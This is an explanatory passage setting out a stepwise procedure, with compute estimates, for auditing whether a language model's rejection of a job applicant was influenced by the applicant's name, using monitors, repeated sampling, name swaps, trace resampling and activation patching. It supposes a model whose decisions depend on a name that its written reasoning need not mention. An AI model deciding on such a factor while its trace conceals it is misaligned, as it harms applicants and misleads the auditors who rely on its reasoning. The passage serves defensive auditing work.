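Suppose a model has rejected a job applicant, and an auditor suspects that the applicant's name influenced the decision. The auditor could run tests in the following order, starting with those that take the least compute. The token counts assume a trace of 4,200 tokens, the average in the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues.

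1. Save the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the trace and the decision, and write down the suspicion before testing it. At this stage the auditor can say only what the model wrote and decided.

2. Read the whole trace, including the parts that look idle, and run a monitor over it. Check every stated fact against the prompt. The auditor can now say whether the text contains evidence of the suspected problem. They shouldn't say which sentence was decisive, because people and language models are both poor at judging that by reading.

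3. Run the same prompt 100 times, which takes about 0.4 million tokens. This shows how often the model rejects this applicant. If it does so in 98 runs, the route taken in one trace probably mattered little. If it does so in 50, another run could easily have gone the other way.

4. Change only the name and compare the rejection rates. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 392 runs of each version, or 3.3 million tokens. With a clear difference, the auditor can say that the name affects the model's decisions on this résumé, whether or not any trace mentions it. They can't say that it decided this particular run. One pair of names could also differ in ways other than ethnicity or gender, so a broader claim needs several pairs.

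5. If the name matters, move the opening parts of the trace into the prompt with the other name, as in the hint experiment. Testing 15 points with 100 rollouts each takes about 3.2 million tokens. Do the same with rejections written under the other name, as a control. The auditor can then estimate how much of the name's influence the written reasoning carries.

6. Run rollouts from evenly spaced points under the original prompt and look at the shape of the curve. If the chance of rejection jumps, halve the interval until one sentence is left, then repeat the test with fresh rollouts. The auditor can say that this sentence changed the chance of rejection in this trace, by a stated number of points. If the chance rises steadily, they should report that the influence is spread out and not name a sentence.

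7. Parse the trace to find facts that the decision seems to need, including ones the model would have written on almost any run. Test these with counterfactual++ importance, or by changing a fact in a way that should reverse the decision. The auditor can say that the decision depends on that content under the named test. A parse without such a test shows only how the argument reads.

8. If the model's weights are available, patch the activations at the steps that remain in question. A change in the decision shows that those activations carry information the decision depends on. If nothing changes, the auditor can say only that this patch had no effect, because the information may have reached the answer by another route.
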